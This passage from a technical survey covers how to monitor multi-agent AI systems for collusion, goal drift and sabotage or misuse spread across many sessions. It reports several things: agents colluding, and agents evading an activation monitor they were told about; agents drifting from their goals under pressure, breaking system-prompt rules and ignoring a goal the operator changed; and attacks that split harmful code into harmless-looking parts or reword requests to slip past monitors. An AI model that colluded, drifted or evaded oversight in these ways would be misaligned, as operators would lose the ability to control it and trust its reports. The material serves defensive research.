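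They also found that the timing of the test can inflate results. After the vote, a rule that flags any group in which someone voted for the target has an AUROC of 0.990, but before the vote there are no votes for it to check. Their main results therefore use only the discussion and count every attempt, including the 588 that failed.

A probe that detects instructions to collude can still be useful. An operator with a trusted log of what the agents read can search it for such instructions, but an attacker might deliver them through a channel the log doesn't cover. The probe's alarm would then be valuable even if the agent had declined to collude, because it would show that someone had tried to recruit it.

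### What public messages reveal

In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To estimate how much a reader of the discussion could detect, Mohsin and Rahman had a language model label the position each message supported, then trained a classifier on every agent's position in every round. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, this classifier caught 5% of attempts, while the probe trained with decliners caught 86%.

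The 5% ceiling that Mohsin and Rahman describe applies only to monitors that rely on stated positions. In the same test, a classifier based on word counts caught 20% of attempts, and Mistral-Small-24B caught 25% by reading the conversation, so wording and tone evidently contain some evidence that positions don't. Both rates are far below the probe's, but much of the probe's lead comes from the instruction, which never appears in public.

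Other kinds of collusion can be easier to detect from text. Mohsin and Rahman also tested episodes released by Shi, Zhang and Yang, and got almost the opposite of NARCBench's result. Their probe did no better than guessing, while a simple word-based classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. The two studies used different runs, and NARCBench's count covered only justifications and reflections, so their results may be compatible. Together they suggest that how visible collusion is in text depends heavily on the setting and on which part of the record the monitor reads.

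### What survives the controls

Mohsin and Rahman found some evidence that activations also reflect the agent's own decision. They gave a group of agents the same collusion instruction and let each one choose whether to follow it. A probe trained to separate colluders from decliners can't rely on the instruction, since both received it. In scenarios it hadn't seen, this probe separated clear colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.98. Once the instruction was no longer in the context, it separated colluders from decliners with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the earlier probe.

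The decision probe is still weak as a monitor. Its best version caught 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one committee in 1,000 colludes, about one alarm in 23 would be real. Its worst errors involved honest agents who had agreed on something in private. Training it on more choices didn't help much, which suggests that the signal itself is the limit, at least in a 14-billion-parameter model.

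The other positive result concerns goals that come from training instead of a prompt. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on colluders' replies, with the instruction removed, and another on the replies of agents who had coordinated honestly. In a pilot test whose prompts never mentioned collusion, the first copy voted for the colluders' target 96% of the time and the second never did. The probe trained with decliners separated the two copies with an AUROC of 0.995, and 0.991 on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the target. So the probe can't be responding only to an instruction in the context.

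Setting a threshold was harder. The threshold from the main benchmark, meant to give 1% false alarms, flagged every run with the collusive copy but also 21% of runs with the honest copy and 28% with the original model. The decision probe raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probe may have picked up on the style of the colluders' replies. The test also doesn't show that probes can detect a collusive goal that a model develops by itself.

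Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. With one method of combining the scores, the share of attempts detected fell from 87% to 71% when the agents knew that a monitor was reading their activations, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade it. False alarms also fell to almost zero, so resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. Mohsin and Rahman didn't train any agents to beat the probe, which would be a more demanding test.

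### Coordination and correlation

Honest agents can agree far more often than they would by chance. Suppose two agents review the same proposals, half of which are sound. Without any contact, each agent approves 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the others. They agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so a monitor with a baseline of 50% agreement would flag them for collusion. Two copies of the same model would probably agree even more often, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

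Idowu and colleagues say the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI agents for collusion is distinguishing coordination from correlation. Shared training data, similar designs and a common environment can all make independent agents look coordinated. Idowu and colleagues suggest comparing the agents with a baseline for their field, but note that in new applications nobody may know what normal competitive behavior looks like.

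Compartment labels could help provide this baseline. The operator can run copies of the agents in separate compartments, give them the same proposals, and measure how often they agree. Since the copies had no contact, any agreement comes from their shared training and inputs. If isolated copies agree on 93% of proposals and the deployed agents on 94%, collusion could explain little of the deployed agents' agreement. But this comparison detects only the effect of contact. If isolated copies all inflate their bids in the same way, the baseline will make the inflated bids look normal. The operator therefore needs a separate standard for harm, such as the price that a different model or a person would have offered.

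Antitrust authorities treat a suspicious pattern as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Idowu and colleagues describe how electricity regulators look for unusually uniform prices and for producers that hold back capacity together, while procurement authorities look for signs that bidders are taking turns to win. Some screens work even when only some of the bidders collude, which is the same problem as finding an unknown group of colluding agents. Investigators then audit flagged cases in detail for stronger evidence, such as messages or an explicit agreement. Sometimes a participant supplies that evidence, as when MAN revealed the European truck cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

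An AI agent's confession would be harder to verify than a cartel member's, and there may be no agreement to find. But unlike a cartel investigator, the operator of AI agents can rerun the events with the suspected messages removed. If the agents normally agree on 95% of decisions but on only 82% without the messages, the messages caused the difference. About 100 decisions under each condition would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* originally included a causal test of this kind in its definition of collusion, but replaced it with correlation because such reruns aren't always possible.

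Even a causal effect doesn't prove collusion, because honest agents also change their decisions when they share evidence. Someone still has to judge whether the messages were legitimate and whether the result harmed anyone. If the work doesn't require a channel, closing it may be easier than judging every message. The European Commission did something similar in container shipping, where companies had been publicly announcing future price increases. It required them to stop publishing non-binding price intentions and did not fine them. For AI agents, closing every channel between two groups would also let the operator certify their separation with compartment labels.

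## Detecting slow goal drift

Small changes in an agent's behavior from one episode to the next can add up to a large change. Suppose monitors track the share of risky actions for which an agent asks permission, and each monitor accepts a change of up to 0.001 from the previous episode. The share can then fall from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes while passing every check.

If no step is larger than ε, the distance from the start obeys

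*d*(*P*ₜ, *P*₀) ≤ *d*(*P*₁, *P*₀) + … + *d*(*P*ₜ, *P*ₜ₋₁) ≤ ε*t*.

So these checks guarantee the drift limit *D* for only about *D*/ε episodes, which is 250 if *D* is 0.25. A tighter tolerance would only delay the point at which drift could exceed *D*, and monitors couldn't enforce it. By Xu's estimate, distinguishing a distance of 0.001 from zero takes on the order of a million reruns in each condition.

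Reading more neighboring episodes doesn't help either. A monitor that reads episodes 600 to 610 sees the share fall from 0.400 to 0.390. It would see the same fall if the agent had started at 0.400 and stayed there until episode 600, and that history complies with the limit. The property therefore fails the indistinguishability test at any radius that doesn't reach back to the baseline.

### A fixed copy of the baseline

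The repair is a label that carries a copy of the baseline from episode to episode. Let *R* be the baseline that the operator recorded before deployment, and let *b*ᵢ be the copy on episode *i*. The monitor at episode *i* makes two checks:

1. The copy matches the previous one (*b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₋₁). At episode 0, it matches the operator's record (*b*₀ = *R*).
2. Present behavior lies within the limit: *d*(*P*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ) < *D*.

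If every monitor accepts, the first copy of the baseline is authentic and every later copy matches it, so the second check compares each episode with the true baseline. If an agent writes a more convenient baseline, the monitor where the copies disagree raises an alarm, as with the copied identifier for the signing key. No source cited here proposes this label for AI agents.

The label's size depends on how finely the baseline describes behavior, not on the number of episodes. If shares are rounded to the nearest 0.001, each takes 10 bits, and the last share follows from the others, so a baseline with *k* categories needs 10(*k* − 1) bits. With twenty categories, the label takes 190 bits, and rounding can change the measured distance by up to 0.0095, so the limit must allow for that error. If the baseline is a large set of reference transcripts, the label can be a 256-bit hash of it.

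An operator who can build *R* into every monitor doesn't need the label. The label is more useful when agents have different baselines and their monitors don't share a central store.

An agent's own context is a poor place to keep the only copy of its original goal. *Context compaction* shortens an agent's history to make room for more, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that it can silently erase material the agent still needs. Keeping the context short isn't a reliable safeguard either. In a simulated vending-machine business that the survey describes, agents sometimes fell into loops and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear link to how full the context was.

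### Drift that reverses

Monitors could instead cap the running total of changes, which only requires each monitor to add the latest one, as with the count of transfers. The total is never smaller than the distance from the baseline, so the cap rules out excessive drift. But the total also includes changes that are later reversed. If the share alternates between 0.80 and 0.79, the total reaches 1 after 100 episodes, although the agent never moves more than 0.01 from its baseline.

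Noise makes the overstatement much worse. Suppose the true share stays at 0.80 and the monitor estimates it from 100 risky actions per episode. Successive estimates differ by about 0.045 on average, so the sum of these differences passes 4 within 100 episodes.

Keeping the signs fixes this, because +0.01 and −0.01 cancel. But a signed total for each category is present behavior minus the baseline, so it contains the same information as the baseline copy and takes up about as much space.

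### How many episodes a small shift takes

Suppose each episode gives one score, baseline scores follow a normal distribution, and drift raises their mean by 0.1 standard deviations. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% raises an alarm when a score is more than 2.33 standard deviations above the baseline mean. After the shift, a single episode exceeds this threshold only 1.3% of the time. Averaging *n* independent episodes gives

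detection rate = Φ(0.1√*n* − 2.33),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With 1,000 episodes the rate is about 80%, and with 2,000 it is about 98%. These figures assume that the operator knows the baseline mean exactly. If the operator also had to estimate it from 2,000 episodes, the detection rate for 2,000 new ones would drop back to about 80%.

Running many copies of an agent supplies the data faster. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculated the smallest drop in accuracy a monitor can detect from the last 20 turns of a conversation. If accuracy starts at 80%, and the monitor has a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the smallest detectable drop is 24 percentage points for one conversation, 10 for six pooled conversations, and 5 for 18. Pooling helps only if the copies drift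 together, since 17 unchanged copies would mostly hide a change in the eighteenth.

### The cumulative-sum test

Averaging fixed blocks of 2,000 episodes has a drawback. The monitor has to wait for each block to end, and if a shift begins halfway through, the earlier episodes dilute it. The *cumulative-sum test*, or CUSUM, updates its evidence after every episode instead. The operator chooses two distributions of scores, *f*₀ for the baseline and *f*₁ for the smallest shift worth detecting. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe the procedure:

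1. Start with *W*₀ = 0.
2. After episode *n*, compute ℓ(*x*ₙ) = ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)), which is positive if the score fits the shift better than the baseline.
3. Set *W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓ(*x*ₙ)).
4. Raise an alarm if *W*ₙ is at least *b*, a threshold chosen in advance.

For normal scores with standard deviation 1 and a shift of δ, ℓ(*x*) = δ*x* − δ²/2. With δ = 1, the monitor adds each score minus 0.5. If the scores are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6, the sum goes 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2, 2.3. With a threshold of 2, the monitor raises an alarm at the fifth episode, although every score is well below 2.33.

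The floor at 0 stops a good history from offsetting later drift. Without it, with δ = 0.1, the sum would fall by 0.005 per episode on average before the shift and rise by 0.005 afterward. After 10,000 good episodes, it would take about 10,000 drifted ones just to bring the sum back to 0.

The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and delay. For a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, a standard approximation gives these averages, with the sum at 0 when the shift begins:

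| Threshold *b* | Episodes between false alarms | Episodes from shift to alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 190 | 90 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 |
| 4 | 11,000 | 630 |
| 6 | 89,000 | 1,020 |

Xie and colleagues show a simulated run with this same shift. A threshold of 2 detected it after 60 observations, sooner than the average in the table, while a threshold of 1 gave a false alarm at observation 112. When false alarms are already rare, making them ten times rarer adds about (ln 10)/*K* episodes to the detection delay, where *K* is the average increase in the sum per drifted episode. Here *K* is 0.005, so the extra delay is about 460 episodes. Halving the shift would quadruple the extra delay.

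CUSUM also detects gradual drift if the baseline stays fixed. If the mean shifts by 0.001 standard deviations per episode, the sum reaches a threshold of 4 after roughly 300 episodes, when the mean has shifted by about 0.3 standard deviations. The monitor doesn't need stored transcripts, because it can pass *W*ₙ on as a label, which the next monitor can check as it would a running count.

### Baselines that move

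A fixed baseline causes false alarms when agents have good reasons to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that learned the answers to 50 questions from each other. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time. A monitor with limits set during an early period repeatedly raised alarms at this ordinary learning, while one that recalculated its limits from the last 200 observations raised few.

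The researchers then had one agent replace up to 75% of its answers with a planted phrase. When the agent reached that rate within 10 steps, the moving limits exposed the change. When it took 800 steps, the limits moved with the change, so the system mostly stayed within them while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and didn't recover.

CUSUM has the same weakness if its reference moves. Once a 200-observation reference window contains only data from after a sudden shift, the shifted behavior looks normal. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. But their monitors have access only to the agents' answers, and a record of which changes people have approved would add information that the answers don't contain.

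### Correlation, changing tasks and unmeasured behavior

The figures for averaging and CUSUM assume independent episodes. Xie argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) that a deployed model's interactions depend on each other, because earlier responses and feedback shape later prompts. If successive scores have a correlation of 0.5 that halves with each further episode, 2,000 episodes carry only as much information as 667 independent ones. A monitor that kept the threshold for independent episodes would have a false-alarm rate of 9% instead of 1%. With a corrected threshold, it would detect the 0.1 shift 60% of the time instead of 98%.

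Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that evaluates each score given the earlier ones, but it requires a model of how the scores depend on each other. Even ordinary CUSUM usually needs a known or simple baseline distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this requirement as impractical for the outputs of generative AI and proposes a method that learns what kind of change to look for as the data arrive.

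A change in the mix of tasks can look like drift. Suppose an agent asks permission before 90% of deletions and 50% of configuration changes. If deletions fall from three quarters of these actions to half, its overall rate drops from 80% to 70%, even though its behavior on each kind is unchanged. Comparing each kind separately avoids this mistake. Rerunning a fixed set of test tasks also works, as long as the agent doesn't recognize the tests and behave differently on them.

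Drift can also occur in something that nobody measures. In one of Şenol's experiments, models kept track of budgets, inventories and similar records over 100 turns. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last 20. Meanwhile, the similarity score for its repeated answers rose from 0.94 to 0.98, and its logical coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. The model lost accuracy rather than changing its goal, but an agent whose goal had changed could also stay consistent and coherent. The decline began in the first few turns, before any detector could have established a baseline.

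### Experiments on language-model agents

In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) began the experiments on goal drift by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio with either profit or low emissions as the goal. The models then received emails and news articles that pressured them toward the other goal without ordering a change. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in a run without pressure, minus the share in the run with pressure. Shares of 80% and 60%, for example, would give a score of 0.2. The run without pressure served as a fixed baseline, and each setting had 20 runs.

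The four models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when a plain prompt set profit as the goal, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it set low emissions as the goal. A prompt that told the agent to pursue only its goal reduced drift significantly in every case.

In another test, the agent first pursued profit for up to 64 steps as a means to its real goal of low emissions, and then had to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of profit-seeking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all those it already held. In general, the agents drifted more by failing to act than by acting wrongly, so a monitor that checks only new purchases would miss much of the drift.

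Arike and colleagues suspected that agents copy patterns in their own history. Replacing the first phase with filler text of the same length mostly produced little drift, while filling it with examples of meaningless replies produced more. They consider this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test and found almost no drift over 30 steps in models from 2025, though the older GPT-4o mini did drift. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test that also involved switching goals, only GPT-5.1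 consistently returned to the goal. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited.

The inherited drift depended on the setting. When the agents had to order patients in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from a drifted agent under pressure. Still, a handoff is a weak point for step-by-step monitoring, because if the new agent continues what the old one was doing, comparing neighboring episodes won't reveal the drift. A baseline label from the operator, rather than from the previous agent's transcript, would reveal it.

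Drift also occurs in coding. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 tasks in a row under a rule in the system prompt, and put arguments against the rule in the code comments. In one experiment, the rule was to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini followed it at first but broke it in all ten runs by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it. So a compliance check at the start of a run can be misleading, at least for some models.

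All these experiments measured drift within a single run, over tens of steps and usually under deliberate pressure. They don't show how often agents drift by tiny amounts over thousands of episodes. Notes and shared files could carry drift from one episode to the next, as a transcript did in the handoff tests, but testing this would need a separate experiment.

### Lost intentions and wrong objects

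An agent can drift because it loses its intention, or because it keeps the intention but applies it to the wrong object. For example, an agent assigned to delete project X's temporary files might forget the task and start reorganizing folders, or it might delete project Y's temporary files instead.

In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) tried to separate abandoning a plan from choosing the wrong target, using an agent that plays puzzle games. Ordinary code stored the agent's plan and handled its targeting. When Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the share of steps on which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0 to 1, while the rate of wrong targets stayed at 0. Removing a separate aid that linked goals to objects didn't increase wrong targets either, because the code still caught them.

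The first result is less striking than it sounds. In the condition without the stored plan, the software still computed the plan that the full system would have followed but never showed it to the agent, so the agent was scored as having abandoned a plan it couldn't see. The result also comes from one game, with only two usable runs in that condition, and the agent didn't complete any level in the project's 52 runs.

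The distinction is still useful for designing labels. A monitor can't tell from the label "delete temporary files" alone that an agent is working on the wrong project. If the label also contains the project's identifier, the monitor can compare the identifier with the files named in the tool calls.

### A trained supervisor

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a supervisor model to watch another agent and intervene when that agent seemed to stray from its task. The supervisor first makes a quick estimate of whether intervening would affect the outcome. If so, it reasons longer and writes guidance. On seven question-answering benchmarks, the trained supervisor raised a search agent's average score from 42.7 to 49.4 with about one intervention per task. An untrained supervisor raised the score by only 1.8 points.

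In a team of five agents, the trained supervisor raised the score by 5.3 points when it could intervene at every handoff, while the untrained one lowered it by 7.1. The trained supervisor also raised the scores of three other search agents, which weren't used in its training, by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

These results are good evidence that the supervisor improves answers, but much weaker evidence that it detects goal drift. Shen and colleagues define drift as letting a temporary subgoal displace the task, such as searching for information the agent already has. Their main results are answer scores, numbers of interventions and numbers of steps, none of which directly measures whether the supervisor recognized drift. The supervisor was also a stronger model than the agent it was trained with, so some of the gain may come from better ideas about where to search. Because the supervisor follows one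 task at a time, it would miss drift that builds up across tasks.

### Who sets the baseline

All of these methods treat the baseline as correct. If the agent had already drifted when the operator recorded the baseline, monitors would accept the drifted behavior and raise alarms if the agent improved. Helm and colleagues note that an adversary active during the reference period can shape the standard used to judge all later behavior. The operator should therefore record the baseline before deployment, and someone should compare it with what the agent is supposed to do. That comparison takes judgment because a departure from the rules is not always unwelcome. In the coding experiment, GPT-5 mini broke its rule by adding a security check, which some operators would welcome.

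A monitor also cannot reliably tell from behavior alone whether a change is legitimate. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers have no general criterion for goal drift. An agent might change its priorities because it received new intelligence or because it misunderstood its orders, and distinguishing the two remains an open problem. With a record of approvals, a monitor can instead check whether an authorized person signed the change, which is easier.

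Such a record can fit into the baseline label. Each copy gets a version number, and monitors allow the copy to change at an episode only if a signed record gives the old baseline, the new baseline and that episode's number. The episode number prevents agents from reusing an approval that people later reversed. Agents must not have access to the signing key.

Approved changes can add up just as unapproved ones can. Twenty changes of 0.05 can cross the whole scale, even if nobody would have approved the overall change. Each label should also keep the original baseline so that reviewers can see how far a proposed version would be from it. With 20 categories, the two baselines and a 10-bit version number take 390 bits.

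Updating the baseline after an approved change can also hide an unapproved one. Suppose an agent used to ask permission before 80% of restarts and 80% of deletions, but its rate for deletions has fallen unnoticed to 65%. The operator then decides that the agent no longer needs to ask before restarts. If the operator resets the whole baseline to match the agent's current behavior, 65% becomes the accepted rate for deletions. If the operator changes only the baseline for restarts, the baseline for deletions stays at 80% and monitors can still detect the drop.

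The same applies to the CUSUM evidence. Xie points out that after a real change of regime, an operator may need to suspend old statistical guarantees and rebuild them. But resetting every sum whenever someone approves a change would erase evidence about behavior the change didn't cover. With a threshold of 4, the test takes about 630 episodes on average to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, so resetting it every 300 episodes would often prevent it from raising an alarm. Keeping a separate sum for each kind of behavior lets the operator reset only the sums the approval affects.

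An agent that behaves the same after an approved change may be at fault. Menon and colleagues tested this by changing the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A monitor that looked only for changes in behavior would have missed this, but one that compared the agents with the new baseline would have raised an alarm.

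## Detecting sabotage and misuse spread over many transcripts

An agent can sabotage a project, or a user can misuse an agent, through a series of steps that each look acceptable. This is harder to rule out than collusion or drift. Monitors can use short labels to certify separation or a limit on drift, but how hard it is to certify that no harmful combination of steps exists depends on how the steps combine.

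### How parts combine

In the easiest case, one transcript is harmful by itself, for example because it contains a leaked password. Each monitor can then check its own transcript without labels.

Harm can also depend on a count, as with the earlier cap of 100 transfers. Monitors can check such a cap by keeping a running total. Even a partial count is evidence, since a monitor that has found 90 transfers in half the episodes has good reason to expect a violation.

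In the hardest case, harm requires all the parts together. A monitor that has read four of five parts may have no evidence of harm, just as a monitor that read only one agent's coin flips had no evidence of collusion.

Labels can still be short if the operator knows the recipe in advance. For a recipe with five named steps, each label has five bits that show which steps have occurred so far. The monitor copies the previous label, sets the bit for each step in its own log to 1, and raises an alarm if all five bits are 1. If the steps do harm only in a fixed order, the label only has to record the furthest step reached, which takes 3 bits.

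But in a large deployment this label would constantly produce false alarms. If each step occurs in 1% of episodes for ordinary reasons, all five will almost certainly appear somewhere among 10,000 episodes, even if nobody connects them.

Without a known recipe, the number of candidate combinations depends on how many parts the harm requires. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a decomposition attack as a set of requests that together achieve a harmful goal, none of which achieves it alone. This definition doesn't specify whether two requests are enough. A set of 10,000 episodes contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples.

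| What makes the whole harmful | Label along a line of episodes | Size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One bad part | None | 0 bits |
| More than 100 transfers | Running count | 7 bits |
| Five known steps, in any order | One bit per step | 5 bits |
| Five known steps, in a fixed order | Furthest step reached | 3 bits |
| Any harmful combination | Possibly a full inventory of the parts | 1,000 bits across one link, in the earlier example of two teams and 1,000 tools |

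### Labels for assembled objects

An operator can avoid the last row by claiming only that no episode has assembled a harmful object. The following *assembly label*, which no source cited here proposes, supports this claim.

Suppose the software around the agents gives an identifier to every program, command or release that an episode puts together. Each part's label names the object it enters, and the object's label lists its parts. The monitor makes three checks when the episode assembles the object:

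1. The list matches the files that, according to the log, went into the object.
2. Every part on the list names this object.
3. The assembled object is harmless.

The third check detects the harm. The first two ensure that the monitor judges the object the agents actually built, and they let investigators trace a suspicious part to every object that contains it. At 14 bits per identifier, a part used in 20 objects needs 280 bits of identifiers.

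In the earlier example, C3 ran a script that copied customer data to a backup address given in A1's plan. The plan, the script and the database would all list C3's command as their object. Before the command runs, C3's monitor would see it with the address and the database filled in. The monitor could check whether this address may receive customer data, which is much easier than judging whether the plan looks suspicious.

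A monitor doesn't have to wait for the last part of a sabotage or misuse attempt if it can tell early enough from the transcripts what the parts affect. For example, when several agents submit code changes for the same release, the operator can build the release in an isolated environment and review the combined changes before accepting any of them.

Assembly labels miss anything that people or agents assemble outside the record, as well as harm whose parts never come together in any single episode. For example, one agent might open a network port and another might start a service that listens on it. To catch this, the operator would have to treat the server's whole configuration as an object and check it after every change.

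Rewriting text can also remove its labels. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* describes a case in which one session summarizes a secret in neutral prose and a later session sends the summary out in a status update, with nothing to show that it came from a protected source. To prevent this, the surrounding software would have to copy the label to everything an agent writes after reading the secret. That is safe, but it would also label much text that has nothing to do with the secret.

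### Reading the assembled object

The third check also assumes that the monitor can recognize a harmful object. Hu and Wang tested this with attacks in which three parts form a harmful program only after a final agent assembles them. On AgentDojo, they used the benchmark's own trained detector and changed what it scored.

| What the monitor scored | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Each part, while the parts still contained suspicious traces | 0.82–0.84 |
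| Each part, once the parts looked ordinary | About 0.50 |
| The ordinary-looking parts joined into one text | About 0.50 |
| Whether the parts could be grouped and ordered into one object | 1.000 |

Splitting the program defeated the detector only when the parts also looked ordinary. In that case, the total variation bound implies that a monitor checking each part separately can barely distinguish them from harmless parts. Joining the text gave the detector all the parts but didn't help, because it still didn't check how they fit together. The perfect score in the last row comes from a view designed for this kind of attack, so it shows that the evidence exists but not how well a general monitor would find it.

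Blocking the attacks was harder than detecting a relationship between the parts. Hu and Wang ran 50 attacks on one model, with each monitor set to flag 5% of harmless traffic. A monitor that read every part without the method for reconstructing the program blocked none. A language model that guessed at reconstructions blocked 6, and AgentDojo's detector blocked 10 when it read the full transcript. A monitor given the reconstruction method blocked all 50. Hu and Wang present this result as an upper bound, since a real defender wouldn't have that information.

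Another monitor learned only from harmless examples and checked the assembled text for the structure of code. Its average AUROC was 0.874, but this fell to 0.090 when the harmless traffic contained real code. At that score, the monitor nearly always ranked ordinary code as more suspicious than the attack. The lower score is the relevant one for a company whose agents mostly write software. On harmful instructions in plain language, a monitor of this kind scored 0.406.

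The best place to read an assembled program is probably where it is about to run, because it must be executable by then. There is no comparable place to read a plan or a misleading argument spread over many messages. Hu and Wang's main experiments cover only code, with three parts in a single episode, and leave other kinds of harm as an open problem.

Their work also gives a reason to distrust high scores for per-step monitors. On R-Judge, a benchmark of agent transcripts, a classifier that used only transcript length reached an AUROC of 0.940. Its performance fell to chance when the attacks had the same lengths as harmless transcripts.

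### A monitor with memory across accounts

Attackers who use several accounts deprive the monitor of any record of which parts belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a stateful monitor that guesses the missing edges from how similar the requests are. For each new request, it does the following:

1. **Score.** A standard monitor reads the request with its context and gives it a suspicion score *s* between 0 and 1.
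2. **Embed.** A model converts the same text into a vector *e*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. **Cluster.** The system finds the cluster whose center *c*ⱼ has the largest inner product ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩ with the new vector. If that product is below a threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the existing one, and the center moves slightly.
4. **Escalate.** If the score is high, or if the cluster has accumulated enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones in the cluster. It then allows or refuses the request.

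A cluster has enough evidence when its *k* highest scores are each above a minimum and add up to more than a threshold. Suppose *k* is 4, the minimum is 0.3 and the threshold is 1.6. If four requests from different accounts have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, the scores add up to 1.8 and trigger a review, although none of the requests would be suspicious enough alone.

Clustering keeps the monitor fast. With a million earlier transcripts grouped into 1,000 clusters, it makes 1,000 comparisons for each request instead of a million. Only escalated requests wait for the second model, and Brown and colleagues report negligible added delay for about 99% of traffic.

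The monitor was tested on simulated traffic that mixed harmless conversations with split-up cybersecurity attacks. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
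| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one setting with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the measured delay fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. There, it caught 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor would have had to refuse 9.01% to catch as many. An attacker may still be able to do serious damage in 25 harmful steps.

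In the figures above, the stateful monitor catches fewer campaigns in heavier traffic at low false-alarm rates, but its lead over the standard monitor doesn't clearly shrink. The lead is 6 to 12 points in the lighter traffic and about 11 in the heavier, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the false-alarm rates differ. Brown and colleagues say the lead narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. Real platforms may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, and these tests don't show how much of the lead would remain.

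For two months, six people who could see the monitor's scores and clusters tried to defeat it. They found that attackers could make related requests look different enough to land in separate clusters, so Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters instead of one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, so the final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries.

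The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, because attackers tried variants of the same jailbreak from different accounts. Adding evidence from other sessions kept raising the detection rate, whereas adding more text from the same conversation stopped helping after a few thousand tokens.

None of this guarantees that there is no attack. The parts of an attack may not resemble each other, and the monitor escalates only when some of them look at least slightly suspicious. If every part looks as ordinary as those in Hu and Wang's hardest tests, the monitor is unlikely to start a review. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps with distributed misuse but doesn't solve it.

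### Selective memory and full logs

The benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* supports keeping a small, selected memory. It has 26 attacks spread over many sessions, plus 14 harmless cases that resemble attacks and 14 that don't. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each case from one session at a time, from the full log, or from 50 fragments that a separate program had selected as the most informative. Another model then reworded the attacks so that the single-session judge would flag as few of them as possible.

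| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms on the 14 harder harmless cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 |
| 50 selected fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 |

The drop in the first row is unsurprising, since the rewording targeted that judge. The second row is more informative because the model missed half the attacks even though the reworded sessions still contained concrete links, such as file paths and tool names, and every log fit within its context window. In six cases, a session looked suspicious when the model read it alone, but the model accepted the full log, in which most other sessions looked like authorized work.

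Together, the three methods caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks. Using all three would also combine their false alarms, and the judge that read single sessions already flagged 9 of the 14 harder harmless cases.

These results come from a small number of cases and a single family of models, and the benchmark comes from a company, Intrinsec AI. Three false alarms in 14 cases are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 5% to 51%. The model that read the selected fragments also had a prompt written for that format, which may explain part of its lead.

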